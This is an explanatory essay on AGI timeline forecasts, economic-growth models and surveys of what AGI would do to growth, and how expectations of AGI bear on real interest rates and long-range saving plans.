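Trend extrapolation is the simplest method. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, applied it to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Their target was an Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

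*d* × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4, but people who like a tool may overrate it. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If uplift is now 1.2 and uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months, the forecast date moves to early 2032. From Kokotajlo's starting point, the date would fall after 2039 only if uplift minus 1 took more than three years to double.

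Pessimistic inputs alone therefore don't produce a date after 2040. A skeptic has to argue that the trend will stop, or that automating software engineering would leave most other mental work unautomated. Both are plausible, and the formula accounts for neither. It extrapolates a few data points from one kind of work at a few companies.

An older version of the method used METR's time horizons, the length of task that a system can complete. Its weaknesses, according to Lifland and his coauthors, are that nobody knows what task length would amount to an Automated Coder and that forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upward. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The change may have been sensible, but it makes the forecast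 date depend on his judgment as much as on the trend.

More elaborate models include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which leads to better AI sooner. The AI Futures Project's November revision relies mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

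Among the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. The median date was later among futures that also matched a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

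These results are less independent of one another than they seem, because several depend on evidence about Anthropic's internal work or on staff reports of their own productivity. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters also tried to find out why their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion. Filtering updates the model's estimate with new data but does not correct whatever made it wrong in August.

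Even a correct date for the Superhuman AI Researcher would not establish the date of AGI. Inferring one from the other assumes that superhuman research soon produces AI that can do everyone else's work too. Erdil's two forecasts show how much this assumption matters. Erdil gives a large chance, 20 percent, to an intelligence explosion before 2029, but a median date for full automation 11 years later.

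Surveys collect judgments from people who may never have made a forecast. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and the other half for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reflects the whole range of opinion, but readers can't tell from it how long each respondent has thought about the question.

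Forecasting websites reward accuracy, which helps most when questions resolve quickly and people learn from their mistakes. A question about AGI gives no such feedback until it happens. Markets that pay in money have a further problem, which AI Impacts points out. Someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone has no financial reason to bet on it, because nobody would collect. Metaculus runs on reputation rather than money and gives forecasters different weights. (Investors' timelines may also show up indirectly in bond prices.)

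*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is still unknown how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question. The arrival of AGI is hard for them to forecast because nothing like it has happened before.

### How forecasts moved between 2020 and 2026

Around 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 50 years, and within five years that estimate had fallen to about five. In February 2025 the median forecast was 4 April 2030. The median on the same question, which Matthew Barnett wrote in 2020, had moved to 2033 by October 2025 and was still 2033 in February 2026. By early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than the February 2025 median.

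The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved in both directions. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 2027, and he later moved it further out. His median for the easier Automated Coder milestone was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. In August, Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that automated coding would take until after October 2070. Three months later, Lifland joined the others in expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

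Surveys of researchers show no clear trend in when they expect AGI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The median for a similar milestone was 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, back within the range of the first survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, conducted in 2024, and sums up the respondents' expectations as "sooner than we thought".

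If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Metaculus forecasters seem not to have done this as their estimate fell from 50 years to five, because they were repeatedly surprised in the same direction. But the estimate moved later in 2025, so the next revision won't necessarily be earlier. Savers waiting for the forecasts to settle may have to wait a long time.

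### Predictions that have come due

Most forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do by now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

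Todd acknowledges having underestimated AI progress. As a panel member in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Scores reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

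The panel's record on METR's benchmark is similar. In its April and May survey, both experts and superforecasters expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 researcher survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent or less. Both groups had the same evidence, but their estimates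 differed by more than 50 percentage points on something that may have happened only a year later.

A different selection of predictions supports the opposite conclusion, that forecasters expect progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims, and four of the five resolved by September were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90 percent of code that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The one correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the pattern is consistent with Todd's. Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would solve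 problems with checkable answers, while bold claims about jobs have come true late or not at all. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

For someone planning a career or a pension, predictions of when AGI will arrive matter more than predictions of benchmark scores, but accuracy on benchmarks seems to reveal little about who is right on AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well. Lifland and Erdil could agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still disagree about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to it than Lifland does.

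Some prominent predictions can't be scored. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is "AGI 2027". The report graded its previous ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, counting a prediction as correct only if all its conditions held. But as Lee points out, the AGI prediction has no definition, so there are no conditions to check.

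Secondhand lists of forecasts also introduce errors. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports a median of 2040 for the 2,778 researchers, but their median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

### Who gives forecasts, and what they gain

People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to study it, work on it and answer surveys about it. The review that describes the framing effect also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Even a representative sample of AI researchers would not correct for who chooses to enter the field. Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate it because they misunderstand its method.

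Company leaders have a more obvious interest, since a chief executive raising tens of billions of dollars benefits if investors believe that AGI is close. The AI Futures Project's interest is in policy. The post in which Lifland and colleagues announced their new dates also calls for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development, and an early date strengthens that case. Academics have a reason to avoid early dates, because one who wrongly predicts AGI in 2028 will be reminded of the mistake for years.

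None of this shows that a particular forecast is wrong, and there is some evidence that interests matter less than one might expect. In the panel's first three waves, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave broadly similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. If working for an AI company greatly distorted people's forecasts, a larger gap should have appeared. However, most of the panel's industry members are not chief executives, and only about a quarter of them worked for five leading AI companies.

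### Planning for a broad range of dates

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over many years instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. He gives two reasons. Well-informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. Forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2050.

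A single forecast year hides how widely the probability is spread. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gave a 28 percent chance in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. The next term is the most likely, but by this forecast a plan that works only if AI arrives then has a 65 percent chance of failing.

Ord warns that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't justify believing whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't reasonably act as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because it is likely to come only once AI has begun to change things. Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for AGI arriving early, when they would be least ready.

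Slow projects can also be worthwhile under broad timelines. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book would have about an 80 percent chance of being in time. Training a student or founding a research field can be even more valuable if AI takes longer, although plans for 2035 shouldn't depend on today's leading companies or political leaders still being in place.

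Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a broad range when nobody can tell who is right, but new evidence can favor one side, which would weaken the argument. Some people will think METR's November estimate, which came after Ord's essay, is such evidence. Part of the spread in forecasts also comes from different definitions rather than real disagreement.

Still, broad timelines remain reasonable even with moderate disagreement about which forecasters to trust. If we take the panel's experts at 20 percent before 2040, Erdil at 50 and Metaculus at 75, the equally weighted average is 48 percent. Doubling the experts' weight lowers it to 41 percent. These averages are rough because the three are forecasting different things, but a reader would have to dismiss all three to justify a long-range plan that ignores AGI.

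## Whether AGI would speed up the economy

AGI would matter little to a saver's plan if the economy kept growing at its long-run pace of roughly 2 percent a year. Economists who have studied how AGI would affect growth give figures ranging from about 3 percent a year to more than 30 percent.

### How growth could become explosive

An economy can reinvest its output in buildings, tools and computers, but it can't use output to make more workers. A simple production function shows why this matters:

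output = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the stock of buildings and equipment, and *A* is productivity. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output, but doubling *K* alone raises it by only 23 percent, because there are too few people to make full use of the new equipment.

AGI could remove this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that once machines can do people's jobs, society can build workers as well as tools. More output then pays for more machine workers, which produce more output. Machine researchers also raise *A*, which speeds up the process.

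Suppose a machine worker and its tools cost as much as they produce in one year, society spends 20 percent of output on new ones, and none wear out. The workforce then grows 20 percent a year. Suppose also that research effort grows in step with output, and that it raises productivity by 1 percent in the first year. Later discoveries are harder to make, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent, which is what US data suggest. Output then grows as follows, starting from 100:

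| Year | Fixed workforce, 2% growth | Machine workers | Machine workers and automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 110 | 249 | 272 |
| 10 | 122 | 619 | 873 |
| Growth in year 10 | 2% | 20% | 29% |

With automated research, growth passes 30 percent in the eleventh year.

These results depend heavily on what a machine worker costs. If it costs five years of its output instead of one, the workforce grows 4 percent a year rather than 20. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30 percent, even with no gain in productivity, if a machine worker costs less than

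$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that society invests. From 2023 chip prices and a best guess at how much computation a human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000. At that price society would have to invest 20 percent of its output, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past. But some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times higher. The cost would then be $150,000, and society would have to invest everything it produced. If chip prices kept halving every 2.5 years, as they had been doing, ten years would bring the required share down to about 14 percent. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and it ignores the likelihood that a rush to build machine workers would push up the price of chips.

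### Whether automating mental work is enough

For machines to build more machines, they have to do physical work such as mining, construction and wiring. AGI as defined here covers only mental work, so it might not start this process by itself.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and treats production and research separately. If machines can replace labor throughout production, growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. If ideas keep getting harder to find at the estimated rate, it raises long-run productivity growth only from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With population growing 1 percent a year, productivity would grow 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

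Growth could still be fast in the early years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. Computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research also produces much larger gains in some fields than in others. In chip design, a roughly 32-fold gain in efficiency has accompanied a doubling of research effort. If the rest of the economy responded even a fraction as well, automated research alone could make growth explosive. However, many discoveries depend on experience from factories, hospitals and other workplaces, which virtual researchers can't produce by thinking faster.

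Automated research would probably also speed up the development of robots needed for physical work. Explosive growth could therefore follow AGI after a delay that depends on how long those robots take to develop. If AGI arrived in 2034 and capable robots took another eight years, a forecast that ends in 2040 would miss most of the effect.

### Why bottlenecks could hold growth down

Suppose a project has 100 one-hour steps that must be done one after another. If machines do 90 of them instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so output can rise at most tenfold. Even that requires the people who did the 90 steps to be able to do the remaining ten. If the remaining work is electrical and the displaced workers are lawyers, the number of electricians still limits the number of projects, and output may not rise at all.

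The economist Charles Jones calls such steps "weak links". One example is the single seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user is not nearly 100 million times as productive. As computing became almost free, people became the scarce part of the work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that someone who learned in 1970 how far computing prices would fall might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

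Jones had earlier modeled this with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, and Trammell and Korinek also describe the model. Output requires many tasks, and as machines make some of them cheap, spending shifts to those that only people can do. If tasks are moderately substitutable and equipment is plentiful, growth is about 2 percent a year when machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. This could continue for centuries, so we should expect steady automation to produce steady 2 percent growth. For growth of 30 percent, machines would have to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

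Erdil and Besiroglu reply that few economic activities are as rigid as the 100-step project. When one product becomes very cheap, people can often use more of it in place of something scarce. If *f* is the share of tasks left to people and machines do the rest without limit, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* measures how easily cheap tasks can replace scarce ones. A value of zero is the strict sequence. Studies of how far equipment can replace labor in the US economy give values between 0.45 and 0.87.

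| Share of tasks left to people | *σ* = 0 (strict sequence) | *σ* = 1/3 | *σ* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

Even the tenfold gain in the strict case would be enormous if it came quickly. It would mean growth of 26 percent a year if spread over ten years, and 8 percent a year if spread over 30.

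But there are reasons to doubt the larger numbers. The estimates of *σ* come from ordinary changes in how firms combine equipment and labor, and may not apply when some tasks become thousands of times cheaper. The formula also assumes unlimited machine work, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They consider the argument from this formula weaker than the argument that reinvestment would cause explosive growth.

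Their stronger argument is that a long record of steady growth is weak evidence against a late acceleration. If machines take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year, rather than 1 percent of those remaining, and *σ* is one half, output grows 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the fifty-first and 23 percent in the ninety-first, because each of the last tasks was holding back everything else.

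Much depends on the speed of automation in the newest weak-link model, presented in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

Two critics of the model quote very different forecasts from it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a forecast that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come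 earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. AGI would by definition take over most of the mental ones. The case that growth would not speed up after AGI therefore depends on physical work, rules that require a person, and how long firms take to change.

### Adoption, regulation and physical limits

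Firms needed decades to reorganize around electricity and computers, and most estimates of AI's effect over the next ten years are small for similar reasons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, because he judges that most tasks exposed to AI have low value or can't yet be automated reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. All these estimates are for AI that leaves most work to people, not for AGI.

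Regulation could slow AI for much longer than technical problems do. Governments could limit the training of large models, or require a human doctor or judge to make the final decision. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. They point out that from the 1780s England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the ban. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because England was trying to keep its machines from other countries while its own factories used them freely. A country that bars AI from its own courts and hospitals can enforce the ban much more easily, since it can inspect them.

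Physical limits are too distant to stop AGI from upsetting a forecast for 2040. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and people use less than 0.02 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before land became a hard limit, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take nearly 18 years. Natural resources would slow growth before then, but they account for less than 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek show that with a share that small, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

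The speed of construction is a more serious constraint. Power plants and chip factories take years to build. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year during its fastest sustained expansion, with a peak of about 15 percent. Explosive growth would have to double that peak, in countries that no longer have foreign technologies to catch up with. Machine workers could help with construction, but only after someone had built enough of them.

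Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. These odds don't apply to a forecast that ends in 2040, because they assume AGI that can do most or all tasks in the economy, including physical ones, and they allow until 2100 for explosive growth to occur.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

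The most detailed survey on these questions, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on it. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts and got 121 usable responses. Only two of the economists came from the group they had chosen for being well known.

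Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it. An ability counted only if the AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

- **Slow:** AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
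- **Moderate:** AI handles nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and could replace most of a customer service team. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses the best people. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and it can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Years of research take months or days. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home and do the full range of factory work.

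Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They then forecast average inflation-adjusted US growth for the five years before 2030 and for the five years before 2050.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2030 | Overall forecast, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 | Typical 80% range if rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
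| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median came close to 30 percent in any scenario, although a quarter of the AI experts expected 10 percent or more by 2050 under rapid progress. The economists' median fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent when the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, whom the sample underrepresented.

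The economists expected larger changes in work and wealth. Under rapid progress, they thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly 10 million lost jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent. However, they expected unemployment to be only 6 percent.

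The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' main reasons for expecting moderate growth: slow adoption, aging populations, political conflict, and shortages of energy and chips. Several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Karger and colleagues also tested whether forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. About 79 percent of the variation in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts came from individual economists' own uncertainty within a given scenario. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement linked to the probabilities of the scenarios for only 0.3 percent. The 2050 forecasts gave a similar result.

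This is good evidence that agreeing on AI's progress would not settle the argument about growth, but the 50-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the point. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that barely meets the description while another imagined something far more capable. The researchers acknowledge this but think it made little difference. The scenarios also stop in 2030, which is a problem for the 2050 forecasts. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 could still disagree about what happens to it over the next 20 years, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics.

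### Whether the rapid scenario amounts to AGI

The rapid scenario meets the definition of AGI used here because its AI matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work for no more than they cost. It goes beyond that definition by including robots that can do most physical work. Some participants assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario specified, which would bring their version closer to AGI alone.

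However, the 2030 column can't show what AGI would do, because it covers growth from 2025 to 2029 and the scenario describes abilities reached by the end of 2030. Only the 2050 column describes an economy that has had such machines for years.

Read that way, 3.5 percent is surprisingly low. After 20 years, the economy would be only about a third larger than with 2 percent growth. In the strict-sequence example, machines would produce the same gain by taking over just a quarter of tasks. The economists are therefore predicting that most of the possible gain will still be missing two decades after machines can do nearly everything. A smaller workforce explains a little of this, and slow adoption could explain more, but such a long delay would be remarkable for machines that can run companies and build factories. The researchers also suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too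 close to past growth because the survey displayed it prominently.

AI has since surpassed parts of the slow scenario. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the scenario's eight-hour mark, although METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance jobs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is hard to reconcile with the scenario's prediction that AI would rarely solve hard problems in new ways. AI is still some way short of the rapid scenario, since the best agents fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

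A higher chance of rapid progress would change the economists' growth forecast very little. If they now gave the rapid scenario a 50 percent chance, the moderate one 40 and the slow one 10, and kept their forecasts within each scenario the same, their average for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.6 to 3.1 percent. Some evidence suggests that forecasts within a scenario stay roughly the same. A separate panel answered the same questions in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. But its economists expected growth of 4.0 percent in 2050 under that scenario, the same as the main survey's unadjusted figure.

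### US growth and productivity in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI building boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

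The growth figure is weak evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs. Building a data center adds to output even if the AI it runs later proves useless. The figure also covers a single quarter, in which output rose by only about 1 percent. The figure is higher than the growth rate economists expect in the 2040s under rapid AI progress, but that does not show that their scenario has arrived.

Productivity is the better test, because output per hour should rise when machines take over work. A rate of 2.1 percent is close to the economists' 2025 baseline of 1.9 percent, so AI can't yet be replacing enough labor to transform the economy. If AI progresses rapidly, the same economists expect productivity to grow 3.2 percent a year in the late 2020s and 4 percent a year in the late 2040s. Several years above 3 percent would suggest that the economy was leaving its old growth path, although causes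 other than AI could also produce such growth. Several more years near 2 percent would support those who expect slow adoption, but would not rule out a later acceleration if the last bottlenecks matter most.

### What each path would mean by 2040

A forecast of 2 percent annual growth implies that the US economy will be 32 percent larger at the end of 2040 than at the end of 2026. The table compares this with the economy's size under four growth rates that could follow AGI. In one column, growth stays at 2 percent until AGI arrives at the end of 2035. The other column shows an extreme case in which the new rate starts at the end of 2026.

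| Growth after AGI | Size in 2040 if AGI arrives at the end of 2035 (2026 = 100) | Size in 2040 if the new rate starts now |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 132 | 132 |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid scenario) | 142 | 162 |
| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid scenario) | 155 | 206 |
| 8% (tenfold gain over 30 years) | 175 | 293 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 444 | 3,937 |

If AGI arrives at the end of 2035 and the economists are right, growth from 2026 to 2040 would average 2.5 percent a year, and a forecast of 2 percent would be an ordinary error. If growth is instead explosive from 2036 to 2040, the average would be about 11 percent, and the economy would end up more than three times as large as forecast. Higher growth would not translate directly into higher returns for investors, because interest rates would probably rise too.

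The gap keeps widening after 2040. If AGI comes at the end of 2035 and growth then stays at 3.5 percent, the economy in 2061, when the 30-year-old saver retires, will be 46 percent larger than a forecast of 2 percent growth implies.

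## Interest rates and the value of distant income

Faster growth after AGI would make the economy of 2061 larger, but it could also make income that arrives in 2061 worth less today by raising the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. When the real rate rises, the present value of every distant payment falls, whether it comes from a bond, a pension or a future employer.

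A zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end of its life, shows how large the effect is. If the bond pays $100 in 30 years and yields 2.5 percent a year, its price today is $100/1.025^30, or $47.67. If the yield rises to 5 percent, the price falls to $23.14, a loss of about half. The same rise in yield would lower the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by only 21 percent.

The same rise helps people who have yet to save. A 30-year-old who wants $30,000 a year in retirement must save about $11,400 a year if savings earn 2.5 percent above inflation, but only about $5,100 if they earn 5 percent. A long-range plan therefore depends on whether AGI would raise real interest rates, and on whether investors already expect it to.

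### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

Suppose someone can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year and then spend 1 + *r* dollars. Three things make the later dollars less attractive:

- **Impatience.** Most people would rather have something now than later. Economists often assume that this alone is worth about 1 percent a year.
- **The risk of extinction.** If there is a 2 percent chance that nobody will be alive next year, there is a 2 percent chance that lending brings no benefit.
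- **Growth.** An extra dollar matters less to a richer person. How much less depends on the person's aversion to uneven consumption. With an aversion of 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption makes an extra dollar about 1 percent less valuable.

People will lend only if the interest rate makes up for all three, which gives a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

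With impatience of 1 percent, an aversion of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3 percent. Explosive growth of 30 percent gives 1 + 30 = 31 percent. AGI that might kill everyone would also raise the rate, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

A mere chance of AGI has a much smaller effect on long-term rates. If AGI makes people very rich, a bond's payment will hardly matter to them, so they value the bond mainly for its payment in a world without AGI. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year zero-coupon bond. Growth is 2 percent until AGI arrives, the yearly chance of arrival is constant, and everyone shares equally in the gains.

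| Chance of AGI by end of 2040 | 30-year real rate if growth rises to 3.5% | If growth rises to 8% | If growth rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

A 40 percent chance of AGI would double the real interest rate if explosive growth followed. If growth rose only to the 3.5 percent that economists expect in the 2040s under rapid AI progress, the same chance would raise the rate by about 0.6 percentage points, which ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide. Bond yields are therefore much better evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth than of whether they expect AGI.

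### What low rates implied in 2022

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI timelines. The real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and had been below zero as recently as March of that year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent. If investors had expected transformative AI, these rates should have been much higher. The three authors concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was wrong.

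They then estimated how much the prospect of transformative AI would raise real interest rates. Their model used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2 percent and later rises to 4 percent. They assumed an 85 percent chance that its arrival would bring 30 percent growth and a 15 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI were impossible.

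The model's baseline of 2.8 percent was well above the real interest rate at the time, so the change from that baseline is more informative than the level. A 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance added 0.5. An even chance by 2032 added 6.5 points and an even chance by 2027 added 13, even though no real rate in the paper's data had exceeded 5 percent.

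This was good evidence that investors in 2022 did not expect an AI-driven growth explosion within ten years. It was weaker evidence against a one-in-ten chance by the 2040s, because half a point is within the model's error. Raising the chance of extinction rather than explosive growth from 0 to 100 percent moved the model's rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so no one could tell from a high real rate which outcome investors expected.

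### Interest rates in 2026

The expectations of people close to AI have still not clearly affected interest rates. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet reflected in rates.

Real yields seem to be higher than in 2022. Bond forecasts mostly follow starting yields, and Vanguard's October forecast for US bonds works out to roughly 3 percent a year after subtracting inflation of 2.5 percent. The comparison with 2022 is rough because Vanguard's figure includes corporate as well as government bonds and covers ten years rather than 30.

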